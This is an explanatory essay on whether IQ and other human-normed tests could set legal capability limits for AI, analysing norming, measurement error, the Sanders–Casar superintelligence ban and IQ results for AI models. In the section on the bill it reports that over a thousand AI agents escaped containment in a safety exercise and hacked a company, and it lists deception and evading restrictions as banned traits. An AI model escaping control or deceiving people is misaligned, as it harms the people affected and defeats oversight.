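# Can human psychometric scales define legal capability limits for AI systems?

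## How human test scores work and what a score limit would have to specify

A capability limit for artificial intelligence (AI) is a legal rule that forbids or restricts systems above some level of ability, so it needs a way to measure ability. Psychologists and examiners already measure human ability with tools such as IQ tests, professional exams and scales that express a child's performance as an age. Could a lawmaker use one of these to set a limit for AI systems?

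IQ tests and many others are human-normed, meaning that a score shows how a result compares with those of a sample of people, called the norm group. An IQ of 120, for example, means that a person did better than about 91 percent of the norm group. Height can be measured without comparing people, but without a norm group an IQ test would give only a count of right answers.

### From right answers to an IQ

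In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) describe building a psychological test as a loop. Researchers define a trait, write items (questions or small tasks) whose answers should vary with it, and collect answers from a sample of the people they want to test. They then check statistically whether the items are consistent with one another, and return to writing items if they are not. They can assign scores only after the items pass this check, and only to members of the population they sampled.

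The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale is the most widely used IQ test for adults. For its fifth edition, the WAIS-5 of 2024, the publisher Pearson tested 2,020 Americans between February 2023 and January 2024. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) reports that the sample had 180 people in each age band from 16 to 69 and 100 in each from 70 to 90, in proportions close to the census for sex, ethnicity, education and region. *Cognitive Aging Revisited* (Winter, Dale and colleagues, 2025) notes that Pearson left out people with intellectual disabilities, psychiatric disorders and neurological conditions. The test's "average person" is therefore a fairly healthy American in 2023.

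Pearson's *WAIS-5 Score Report* (2024), a sample for clinicians, shows how a 70-year-old woman's test points are converted to an IQ. On Matrix Reasoning, a test of finding the missing piece of a pattern, she earns a raw score of 16. A table for her age group converts this to a scaled score of 12, on a scale with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 3. Her scaled scores on the seven subtests that count toward the Full Scale IQ add up to 82, which a second table converts to an IQ of 111.

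Behind the second table lies the formula for a deviation IQ:

IQ = 100 + 15z

Here z is the distance of a result from the norm group's mean, in standard deviations. Seven average subtest scores add up to 70. The woman's total of 82 is 12 points higher, or about 0.73 standard deviations on this test, which gives 100 + 15 × 0.73 ≈ 111.

A percentile rank expresses the same standing as the percentage of people who score lower. On a normal (bell-shaped) curve, 77 percent of people fall below z = 0.73, which matches the rank of 77 that Pearson prints. Equal steps in IQ correspond to very unequal steps in rank. Someone who moves from 100 to 115 passes 34 percent of the population, while a move from 130 to 145 passes only about 2 percent.

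The choice of norm group can affect a score more than the answers do. The woman's 16 points on Matrix Reasoning give her a 12, which is above average, when she is compared with people her own age, but would give her a below-average 9 against people aged 20 to 34. The gap can be larger for whole IQs. People aged 85 to 90 have a mean IQ of 100 against their own age group, by construction, but their mean was 77.8 when Winter and colleagues scored them on the tables for ages 25 to 34. An AI model has no age, so whoever tests it must pick a table, and that choice can change its IQ by as much as 22 points.

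### Age equivalents

Psychologists can also convert a raw score to an age equivalent, the age at which the typical child gets that score. If the typical child gets 20 items right at age eight and 24 at age nine, a raw score of 22 has an age equivalent of eight years and six months, written 8:6.

Age equivalents are a poor unit for a legal limit, although they may look like a natural one to a lawmaker. Pearson's sample *WISC-V Score Report*, for the Wechsler test for children, lists one child's age equivalent as 6 years 6 months for repeating strings of digits and 16 years 2 months for explaining what two words have in common. The same child is at the 91st percentile on both Vocabulary and Visual Puzzles, yet the age equivalents are 11 years 2 months and 15 years 6 months. A year of age doesn't represent a fixed amount of ability because performance on different tasks improves at different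 speeds as children grow.

For copying patterns with colored blocks, the child's result is ">16:10", because the scale stops there. The scale could not usefully extend much further, because average scores eventually stop rising with age. In the adult data of Winter and colleagues, average Full Scale IQ is highest at ages 20 to 24, and even verbal ability peaks at 45 to 54. The typical person does not perform at a superhuman level at any age, so no age on the scale could represent that level.

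### Measurement error

Anyone who takes a test twice is likely to get two different scores. The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between a test taker's observed score and the average they would get over many repetitions:

standard error = SD × √(1 − reliability)

SD is the standard deviation of the scores, and reliability is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between test takers, from 0 to 1. Winter and colleagues give the WAIS-5 an average reliability of 0.97, based on a single sitting, which makes the error 15 × √0.03, or 2.6 points. Among 201 people who took the test twice, about a month apart, the two scores correlated at 0.93. Using that correlation as the reliability raises the error to 4.0 points. Pearson reports an error of 3.0 points for the 70-year-old woman and a 95 percent confidence interval of 106 to 116 for her true score.

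A standard error of 3 points is small by the standards of psychology, but it matters near a legal limit. If the limit is 130 and a test taker's long-run average is 128, they will score 130 or more in about one sitting in four. American courts have faced the same problem in death-penalty cases.

The 3-point error may not apply to a machine, because it comes from people's answers and reliability depends on how much the members of a group differ from one another. A language model may give the same answer a thousand times and then change it when the examiner reorders the options. Sühr and colleagues count this sensitivity among the known weaknesses of AI benchmarks. Estimating a language model's error would require a separate study.

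### The top of the scale

A limit on superhuman AI would presumably be set near or above the top of the range of human scores, where an IQ scale has the least evidence to support it.

On a normal curve, about 1 person in 741 exceeds an IQ of 145, which is three standard deviations above the mean, and about 1 in 31,600 exceeds 160. The norm group for the current children's test, the WISC-V, had 2,200 members, so the expected number is about three children above 145 and 0.07 above 160. A publisher would need about fourteen norm groups of that size to expect one child above 160. For the 2,020 adults in the WAIS-5 norm group, the expected numbers are 2.7 and 0.06. Since Pearson compares people with others of their own age, the relevant group is the 180 people in one age band, which would contain on average about 0.24 people above 145. Statistical smoothing across neighboring bands can make the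 tables more stable, but it can't make up for the lack of people with such high scores.

The counts from actual norming are consistent with this. Raiford, Courville and colleagues (2019) report in *Extended Norms* that only 16 of the 2,200 children reached 150 on any composite score, which combines several subtests. The WISC-V has more than a dozen composites, and the normal curve predicts that about one of the 2,200 children would reach 150 on each.

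An IQ of 200 corresponds to a z-score of 6.67. The normal curve puts about 1 person in 76 billion above that score, but only about 8 billion people are alive. Even these rarity figures are guesses, because real populations contain more extreme scorers than the idealized curve predicts, according to *What does an IQ of 160 mean* from the test vendor RIOT IQ. No sample could show how many more there are at 200.

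Publishers mostly don't print such numbers. The Full Scale IQ on the standard WAIS-5 tables ends at 160, so everyone at or above that level gets 160. Pearson went further for the children's test, at the request of an association for gifted children. Raiford and her co-workers raised the maximum for a subtest from 19 to 28 and for a composite from 160 or less to 210. They then checked the new tables on 108 highly gifted children whom psychologists had sought out over several years. The highest Full Scale IQ among them was 162, so no child in the study reached the scores from 163 to 210. The tables also give the same score to different results at the top. For a child who has just turned six, every raw score from 26 to the maximum of 32 on Matrix Reasoning converts to 28.

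So the IQ scale has no empirical unit in the range where a limit on superhuman AI would fall. A point of IQ between 100 and 115 corresponds to an observable share of people, but no one has measured the share that corresponds to a point between 185 and 200.

If a law set the limit at 200, someone would have to decide which answers from a model amount to that score, and no person's answers show how. This problem would remain even though legal lines may often be arbitrary and 200 may do as well as any other number. Writing harder items would not solve it, because people must answer the items on a human-normed test before those items can anchor a score. A publisher would have to test about 316,000 people to expect even ten to score above 160.

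One workable version of a score limit could cover any system that reaches the test's ceiling, say 160 on the WAIS-5, and treat all such systems alike. This would suit a legislature that wanted to stop AI at about the level of the best human test takers, but not one that wanted to permit some margin above people and forbid more. A model slightly past the ceiling and a model far beyond it would have the same score.

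### What else a score limit has to fix

Scores well below the ceiling can also mislead if the test does not measure in a machine what it measures in a person. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Measurement invariance means that test takers of equal ability have the same distribution of scores regardless of group, and psychologists have formal methods for checking it. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies, in a model's training data, and it is a current concern for published IQ puzzles. Sühr and colleagues compare the general problem of using human tests on machines to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

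Suppose, however, that a test held up despite all this, and a simple draft law barred companies from releasing any AI system with an IQ above 130. This would be a score limit, a rule that takes effect once a system's result on a named measure passes a set value. The draft is badly incomplete, and its drafters would have to settle at least six things.

1. The test, down to the edition and the composite. The WAIS-5 offers four global scores, and for the woman of 70 they come to 101, 109, 111 and 115, all from one set of answers. Between tests there is more disagreement. When 98 sixteen-year-olds took both the WISC-V and the WAIS-5, their IQs correlated at 0.87, which implies a typical gap of seven or eight points between two tests from the same publisher.

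2. The comparison group, which means a country and a year as well as an age. Americans' raw performance on IQ tests rose for decades by the equivalent of about 3 points every ten years, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Winter and colleagues found a slower rise of 1.2 points a decade between the last two adult editions, whose norms date from 2007–2008 and 2023. Even at the slower rate, a model with an IQ of 131 on the old norms would have about 129 on the new ones and become legal without any change to the model.

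3. The number, and how to treat the error around it. A single score of 131, an average of 131 over fifty runs and an interval that lies wholly above 130 are different findings. A rule that demands the last will let some systems through; a rule content with the first will catch some that belong below the line.

4. The testing conditions. Pearson's *WISC-V Interpretive Considerations for Sample Report* (2020) includes a specimen child whose block patterns earn a scaled score of 9 under the ordinary rules, 5 without bonus points for speed and 14 with credit for unfinished designs. That is an extreme case, made for illustration, but for an AI model the equivalent choices are everywhere. Someone must decide whether it may use a calculator or search the internet, how long it may compute, and how many attempts it gets. Evaluators call the effort to draw out a model's best performance elicitation,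 and a limit on capability has to say how much of it is due.

5. The tester. Pearson treats its test material as a trade secret and restricts use of the reports to qualified licensees, so a statute that named the WAIS-5 would depend on a private company's permission and on its future revisions. The tester's interests matter as well. Most people who sit an IQ test want to do well, whereas a developer whose product the law might forbid would be glad of a low score.

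6. The consequence. A score of 131 might bar a company from training the system any further, or only from releasing it, or it might merely oblige the company to notify a regulator and wait. The harsher the penalty, the less a court is likely to tolerate doubt about the other five points. An error of 3 points that hardly matters when the result is a letter to a regulator could matter a great deal when the result is the loss of a system that cost billions of dollars to build.

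## Bills that define forbidden AI by comparison with people

The ban on AI with an IQ above 130 is hypothetical, but a real bill in Congress would ban AI for outdoing people. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. Their short public summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, contains no IQ, exam score or age equivalent. It compares AI with people in words, which a court would have to turn into a finding before anyone went to prison.

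*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, announced the act as "forthcoming legislation". The two lawmakers introduced it on September 23, and it is now S. 5493 in the Senate. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Casar wants the next Congress to take up a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI.

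### Whose performance, and at what?

The first of the summary's two definitions covers any AI system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Because of the word "match", this wording would make a system illegal even if it only equalled people, which is a lower bar than the bill's title suggests. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that "superintelligence" generally refers to AI that surpasses artificial general intelligence, which would equal human reasoning.

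The introduced text seems somewhat narrower. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes it as covering a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Under that wording, a system that only matched human performance would be legal. To be banned, a system would have to exceed human performance in more than half of the domains, whereas "a broad range" might require fewer.

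Neither version specifies whose performance counts as human. Suppose a model beats the typical adult at 90 of an evaluator's 100 tasks, the typical trained specialist at 55 and the best living specialist at 15. If "human" means the typical adult or the typical specialist, the model beats humans at most tasks and its developer has committed a crime. If it means the best specialist, the model is legal by a wide margin. The bill has only the adjective "human", whereas an IQ test at least has a norm group, however badly that group fits a machine.

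The list of tasks is just as open, because tasks have no natural unit. "Practicing law" can be one task or several hundred, and whoever draws up the list can raise a model's share of wins by splitting the tasks it is good at and merging the others, or lower it by doing the reverse. On a literal reading, a pocket calculator exceeds human performance at a huge number of tasks, one for each pair of numbers it can multiply. A court would surely reject that reading, but it would need a principle for choosing and weighting tasks.

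A model can exceed human performance by a small or large margin. It does so if it answers 81 questions correctly where people average 80, and also if it does a year's work in an afternoon. The summary doesn't specify whether performance includes speed. If speed counts, much ordinary software exceeds human performance at its task.

It is also unclear how much AI to compare with how many people. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders' announcement referred to an attack in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. The "system" in such a case could be one agent or all of them together. If it is all of them, the fair human comparison may be a large organization, which can do many things that no single person can.

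Current models already meet the definition if they are compared with the typical adult and the summary's wording applies. The leading models of late 2026 write, translate, program and solve mathematical problems better than most adults, which is a "broad range" in the ordinary sense of the phrase. A developer could still plausibly deny that they meet it if the comparison is with the best specialist in each field and the required share is "most". The sponsors have left these choices to somebody else.

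Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used a similar comparison a year earlier, in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. To count as a superintelligence under their bill, an AI must work autonomously for long periods toward broad objectives, match or exceed people in most domains or tasks, and potentially be able to change itself in ways that escape human control. A campaign statement from the same year, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, refers to AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, which is a much stricter wording, as the table shows.

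| Definition | People to compare with | How many tasks | Margin | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's summary, September 3 | "human" | a broad range | a match is enough | none |
| Introduced bill, as Stan describes it | "human" | most | must exceed | none |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | "human" | most | a match is enough | long autonomous work; possible self-modification beyond control |
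| *Statement on Superintelligence* | all humans | essentially all | significant | none |

None of the four bills contains an IQ score, an exam score or an age equivalent. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favors a ban, drafted a treaty that also contains none of these and instead limits the amount of computation used for training.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill doesn't ban superintelligence, so its definition can be less precise than a ban would require. The bill requires developers to put advanced systems through a federal testing program. The penalty for deploying a system without complying is at least $1,000,000 a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The text on congress.wiki directs the program to help Congress judge whether systems might reach superintelligence, and to draw up options for preventing it, which could include nationalization.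 A rough description of superintelligence is enough for an official who is only watching for it, but not for a prosecutor.

### "Can easily be modified"

The Sanders–Casar summary also covers a system that falls short of human performance but "can easily be modified" to reach it. Without this clause, a developer could release a model with some ability switched off and leave customers to switch it on.

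The word "easily" is less of a problem than it looks, because courts already interpret a similar word in gun law. American law has long covered weapons that people can "readily" convert or restore to firing, and courts judge this by how much time, skill and equipment the job takes. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that treats some kits of gun parts as firearms, partly because a beginner with common tools could finish one in about twenty minutes. A court could apply the same test to a model. An afternoon's fine-tuning on a rented computer would probably count as easy, and a new training run that cost $100 million would not.

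Everyone agrees on what a finished gun does, so a judge can time the work needed to reach that point. For AI, however, the end point is "human cognitive performance", and every uncertainty in that definition also applies to the clause extending it. Users can also add tools, instructions and further training in any combination, so the number of possible modifications is very large.

### Defining the system by what it could do to us

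The summary's second definition covers systems that can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. It does not involve comparing test performance. According to Stan and Cappelletti, the introduced version refers to the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

Perrigo (2026) reported in September, in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, that British lawmakers also have a bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. It defines the forbidden system by what it could do to human authorities, much as the second American definition does. This kind of definition is attractive because it names the harm itself. Nobody has to decide whether a system writes better poetry than a typical adult, and a brilliant system that could not cause that harm stays legal.

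The drawback is that evaluators can't test this kind of capability directly, the way they can test exam performance, because they can't let a model try to overthrow a government. They would have to test component skills, such as hacking, persuasion and long-range planning, and then argue that together these are or aren't enough. Experts will disagree about that last step, and evaluators can't run a trial to settle it.

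This kind of definition still involves some comparison with people, because whether a system can overpower an authority depends on the authority. A system that could disable a poorly defended state might fail against a well-defended one, and the same system could become legal after governments improved their computer security. That may be sensible policy, but it means a developer can't determine a model's legal status from the model alone. The summary's word "undermining" adds another problem, because a modest program that spreads forged documents might undermine a government to some degree without coming close to disempowering humanity.

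### Precursors and penalties

The introduced bill bans superintelligence and any system that displays a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines, according to Reason, as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics, and any one of them makes a system illegal. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify one's own functions.

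Del Schlangen argues in the *Reason* article that this part of the bill would outlaw today's frontier models. His best evidence is the sponsors' September press release, in which they stated that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list. A defender might answer that the sponsors were speaking loosely and that a court would read the statute more strictly. Still, the sponsors' use of the same words for current models is awkward for a law about future ones.

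Deceiving humans is an even broader trait. A poker program that bluffs well has the capacity to deceive humans, and such programs have existed for years.

Individuals face up to 20 years in prison, and companies face forced dissolution, which the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The ban on precursors applies to anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys such a system, and *Reason* notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness in criminal law roughly means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead without justification. An investor who read the sponsors' press release and then put money into a leading AI company might have trouble showing that they didn't know of the risk.

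### Would a court find it too vague?

The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process prevents Congress from punishing people under a law they can't understand. Under the Supreme Court's classic test, from *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), a law is too vague if people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning and differ as to its application". In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Court stressed a second danger, that a vague law leaves police and prosecutors free to choose whom they pursue.

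An imprecise law can still be constitutional. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court upheld a criminal ban on unreasonable restraints of trade, and Justice Holmes observed that people's fate often depends on estimating some matter of degree correctly. Eight years later, in *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.*, the Court struck down a ban on charging an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities because juries had no standard for deciding what price was reasonable. Different juries could have convicted or acquitted on the same facts.

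Under *United States v. Williams* (2008), a law is vague if it leaves unclear what fact must be proved, but not merely because that fact is hard to prove. If Congress banned systems that score above 130 on a given edition of a given test, under given conditions, lawyers could dispute the measurement error, but they would know what had to be proved. A ban based on "human cognitive performance" is closer to leaving that fact unspecified. Two evaluators could agree on every result from a model and still disagree about whether the model was illegal, because one had experts in mind and the other had typical adults.

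In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down a law that lengthened sentences for people whose earlier crimes carried a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had been applying it by imagining the ordinary version of a crime, such as an ordinary burglary, and asking whether that version was risky enough. The Court objected to applying a loose standard to an imaginary case, though it accepted applying one to what a defendant actually did. A judge under the Sanders–Casar bill would have real test results for the model, but would have to imagine the ordinary human it is compared with and an ordinary set of tasks. Under the precursor clause, the judge would also have to imagine a system that doesn't exist yet, because a trait qualifies if it "could lead to" one.

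The government would have two responses to a vagueness challenge. First, courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation, partly because companies can ask a regulator what a rule means before they act. The bill would create a regulator, the Department of Artificial Intelligence, and Roll Call reports that firms would have to submit plans to it before development. The department's rules could supply the missing standard. Second, a law is less open to a vagueness challenge if it requires guilty knowledge. The federal law against drug analogues covers any substance "substantially similar" to a banned drug. That wording is imprecise, but in *McFadden v. United States* (2015) the Supreme Court said that having to prove knowledge reduces concerns about vagueness. The Sanders–Casar bill requires only recklessness, so this argument supports it less.

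A judge might also uphold the law by reading it narrowly, as the Supreme Court did in 2010 when it limited a federal ban on depriving others of "honest services" to bribes and kickbacks. The narrow reading here would probably cover only AI that clearly exceeds the best people at nearly everything. The first definition would then survive the vagueness challenge, but it would not cover current models, which may not be what the sponsors want. If a prosecutor instead charged someone over a model that outperforms typical adults but not experts, the defendant would have a strong case.

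The bill's drafters were able to write an exact rule for its temporary pause, which, according to Stan, applies to systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. The permanent ban carries the heaviest penalties but has the least exact definition.

### Why compare AI with people at all?

Despite these difficulties, drafters have two good reasons to keep the human comparison. The public understands it, and it describes the actual worry. Both reasons came up in a discussion started by the user eggsyntax on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post.

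The first reason matters because a ban needs voters' support. Nearly everyone has a view about machines that are smarter than they are, while few people have one about 10^25 operations. When Sanders explained the bill to the Associated Press, he asked whether anyone wants a superintelligence that "when it becomes smarter than human beings could act independently of human control". Citizens could judge whether the government was enforcing a law written in those terms, but they would have to trust specialists to say whether a technical threshold was still right.

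The second reason for comparing AI with people is that, on this view, the danger depends on their relative abilities. People control other animals, and most machines, largely because people are better at planning and at understanding what is going on. They could lose that advantage if an AI system became better than them at those things. A law that measured only electricity or computer chips could miss this change, because better chips and training methods can make a system more able without any change in the amount of computation. A comparison with people would still be meaningful after such improvements.

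The worry about losing control of AI concerns some abilities much more than others. An AI that surpassed everyone at chess, translation and diagnosing skin disease would not threaten human control, and machines passed people at chess long ago. A system that was mediocre at most things but could break into any computer network might be very dangerous. A broad comparison with people averages all these abilities together. Drafters could restrict the comparison to planning, persuasion, hacking and AI research. That would fit the worry better, but the public would lose some of the simplicity that made the comparison attractive.

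The familiarity of "smarter than a human" also has a drawback, because people understand the phrase differently. Voters who agree on the slogan may want quite different laws, and they would find this out only when a regulator applied it to a product they use.

### Thresholds like those for nuclear weapons

Katalina Hernandez, who writes on AI law and policy, draws a different lesson from arms control, arguing that a ban on superintelligence needs precise thresholds on its precursors, as nuclear treaties have. The sponsors invite the comparison by borrowing their penalties from nuclear law. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* compares the status Sanders wants for superintelligence with that of enriched uranium.

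Nuclear law has the kind of numbers Hernandez has in mind. Inspectors treat uranium as highly enriched once 20 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines a "significant quantity" as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These limits apply to ingredients, so an inspector who finds too much enriched uranium can act well before anyone builds a bomb, without having to prove that anyone could have built a working one with it.

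The Sanders–Casar bill has the precursors but lacks the thresholds, leaving "greatly" in "greatly accelerate" undefined. A November estimate cited in *Reason* shows what a numerical threshold might look like. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development. If "most" means more than half of the increase, AI by itself had raised the rate to between 1.5 and 2 times the old one. That would already exceed a legal limit of 1.5 times, but not a limit of 3 times. Either limit would be clearer to a company than "greatly", although both depend on an estimate that is quite uncertain.

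Thresholds are hard to enforce even for physical quantities. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons underground with yields above 150 kilotons. Each side had to estimate the other's yields from seismic waves, and the same explosion produces weaker signals in some kinds of rock than in others. The American government accused the Soviets of probable violations based on estimates that many seismologists thought too high. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after the two sides had agreed on better verification. They had also accepted from the start that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. A law on AI scores would need some similar allowance for error.

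The analogy is also weaker because no one can say how close an AI system that triples the speed of research is to superintelligence. For uranium, the line is at 20 percent because an enrichment plant has by then done roughly nine-tenths of the work needed for weapons-grade material. Hernandez's thresholds would make the law clear, which matters when the penalty is 20 years in prison, but drafters would still have to guess where to put them.

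### When a rule misses its purpose

Most exact laws use a proxy. Legislatures want voters to be mature, but maturity is hard to measure, so they set a voting age of 18. This excludes some mature teenagers and admits some immature adults. Lawyers would call the rule both overinclusive, because it covers cases outside its purpose, and underinclusive, because it leaves out cases within it.

A limit on AI ability would also make both kinds of mistake, banning some harmless systems and allowing some dangerous ones. Imagine 100 systems, of which 10 are dangerous, and a test on which dangerous systems tend to score higher. A low limit might ban 9 of the dangerous systems and 30 harmless ones. A higher limit might ban only 5 harmless systems but allow 5 dangerous ones. Moving the limit reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, and only a test more closely related to danger would reduce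 both.

How much harm a badly drawn definition does depends on the rule that uses it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes a permanent ban imposed by one country alone. The distinction is reasonable, because a pause that covers too many systems delays some useful products, while a permanent ban keeps them from the public for good. If a rule covers too few systems, a single dangerous one that it misses could do damage that no later amendment would repair. Someone who thinks such damage is likely will accept a lot of overinclusion, which probably explains the sponsors' long list of precursors better than careless drafting does.

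The bill already uses "better than people at most cognitive tasks" as a proxy for danger. A human-normed test would add a second proxy, using IQ to stand in for being better than people at most cognitive tasks. Each proxy introduces its own errors. An AI that could design a pathogen but failed at simple picture puzzles might have a low IQ and stay legal, while a harmless AI that was good at puzzles might be ruled illegal. Congress could make the bill much less vague, and far easier for judges to apply, by specifying a test and a cutoff score. But whether the bill would then cover the right systems depends on what an AI model's score on a human test measures.

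## IQ tests given to AI models

People began giving IQ tests to chatbots almost as soon as they could use them. Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered* describes an early attempt that used verbal parts of the Wechsler adult test. ChatGPT got the maximum score on general knowledge and on explaining how two things are alike. Later, researchers at Google and the University of Washington gave most of the Wechsler test to ten models, and the journalist Maxim Lott began testing models on Mensa-style puzzles in 2024, publishing the results on his website, TrackingAI. A regulator applying an IQ limit to a model would be using numbers much like the scores from these two projects.

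### Turning the Wechsler test into prompts

In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues gave AI models the WAIS-IV, the previous edition of the test. They rewrote each question as a prompt that included the instructions and worked example from the manual. One of two clinical psychologists marked each answer, and the two settled ambiguous cases together. The researchers then converted the results to scores using the norms for people aged 25 to 29.

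Rewriting a spoken test as text makes parts of it easier. In Digit Span, an examiner reads out a string of digits and the person repeats it from memory. A model still has the digits in its prompt while it answers, so its task is closer to copying than to remembering. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that some of their conversions gave the models an advantage. Other details worked against the models. The researchers kept phrases such as "Listen" from the original script, and some models replied that they were text-based and could not hear, a reply the marking rules were not written for.

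Some subtests could not be given as prompts. Block Design requires a person to arrange cubes by hand, so the researchers substituted Figure Weights, a puzzle about balancing scales, as the test's rules allow. They left out the processing-speed subtests, which measure how many symbols a person can copy or check in a limited time. A model has no hand, and its speed depends on the computers it runs on, so the researchers saw no way to give these subtests and keep the human norms valid. Without a processing-speed score, none of the ten models could receive a Full Scale IQ. A law against systems with a Full Scale IQ above 130 on this test would not have applied to any of them, however well they did on the other subtests.

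The models got index scores, which are on the same scale as an IQ. Six of the ten could take images as input, so they have all three index scores. The last column is a plain average, which is not an official Wechsler score.

| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 | 112 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 | 116 |
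| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 | 101 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 52 | 113 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 50 | 113 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 | 124 |

Developers have long since replaced all six models, so these scores don't describe current systems. They still come from the most careful attempt to give language models a standard clinical IQ test.

The working-memory scores stop at 150 because that is the highest score on the scale. The index combines Digit Span and Arithmetic, and four of the ten models had the top scaled score of 19 on both. The ceiling isn't very high on some tasks. The longest string the examiner reads out for simple repetition has nine digits. All ten models repeated it correctly, as do 17.5 percent of people in their late twenties.

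Three of the models in the table had a perceptual score of 50, the bottom of the scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81, although about 90 percent of people would score higher. On Figure Weights, its predecessor, Claude 3 Opus, had a scaled score of 1, the bottom of the human range, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 10, the human average.

### Why no single IQ fits

Gemini 1.5 Flash has an average IQ score of 101, which is typical for a person. But its memory score is in the top 1 percent and its perceptual score is lower than that of 999 people in 1,000, so the average is a poor guide to either ability.

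A single IQ works reasonably well for people because their abilities tend to rise and fall together. A person with a verbal score of 141 will usually have an above-average perceptual score too, whereas GPT-4o's was 58. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues looked up how many people in the norm group had gaps between verbal and perceptual scores as large as the models' gaps. The figure was 0.2 percent for a gap of 64 points and also for one of 89, presumably because the manual's table ends before either. The real share must be far smaller. The two scores correlate at about 0.6 in people, which gives the gap between them a standard deviation of

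15 × √(2 − 2 × 0.6) ≈ 13.4 points

A gap of 64 points is then 4.8 standard deviations, and on a normal curve only about one person in a million has a verbal score that far above their perceptual score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a gap of 64 points, and its profile was one of the two most even among the six models.

Any single IQ figure for such a model depends on the weights the tester chooses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 145 if the tester averages verbal ability and memory, 124 if perceptual reasoning counts equally with them, and 113 if the tester leaves memory out. A limit of 130 would make the model illegal under the first weighting but legal under the other two, even though its answers are the same. There are more principled ways to combine uneven scores than a plain average, but in any average a weakness can offset a strength. A developer could therefore keep a model under the limit by neglecting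 its vision, without making it less able at anything else.

### A test without a human ceiling

Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, tried to remove the ceiling. Their AIQ ("Artificial Intelligence Quotient") benchmark has 428 multiple-choice questions in nine subtests, most of which are modeled on Wechsler subtests but allow much harder questions. The number strings run to 1,600 digits, compared with a maximum of eight or nine in the Wechsler test. Vocabulary questions tend to use rare words, and the pattern puzzles use rules such as the Fibonacci sequence. The researchers wrote one set of algebra problems in two versions, with the same equations described in words or drawn as balancing scales. In another subtest, the model had to identify an essential part that the researchers had erased from each generated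 image.

They gave the benchmark to six versions of Google's Gemini and to six OpenAI models, four of which could take the picture subtests. These are the percentages of right answers for Gemini on six of the nine subtests:

| Gemini version | Vocabulary | Reversing number strings | Algebra in words | Algebra in pictures | Completing patterns | Spotting missing parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
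| 1.5 Flash | 96 | 39 | 46 | 31 | 29 | 53 |
| 1.5 Pro | 97 | 56 | 62 | 28 | 36 | 55 |
| 2.5 Flash | 98 | 67 | 87 | 69 | 53 | 53 |
| 2.5 Pro | 98 | 89 | 90 | 69 | 62 | 63 |
| 3.0 Flash | 98 | 100 | 95 | 92 | 84 | 69 |
| 3.1 Pro | 99 | 100 | 97 | 97 | 80 | 80 |

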